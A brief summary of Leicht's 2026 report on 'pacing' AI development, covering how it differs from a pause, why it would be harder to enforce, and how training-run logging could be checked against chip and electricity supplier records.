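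*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pausing AI development from pacing it, which means setting its speed according to how well society is coping. Leicht says nobody has worked out how pacing would operate, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if nobody does. Pacing requires repeated judgements about security and readiness, so it would be harder to enforce than a pause. It might also last longer, because a government could loosen it without repealing it, as Vermont did with its ban on facial recognition.

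A legislature could set a fixed limit on training and also require approval for release. The record of local bans suggests that even the fixed limit would need the reporting that usually comes with a conditional rule. Developers would have to log every large training run, including reinforcement learning, and inspectors would have to check those logs against the records of chip and electricity suppliers.
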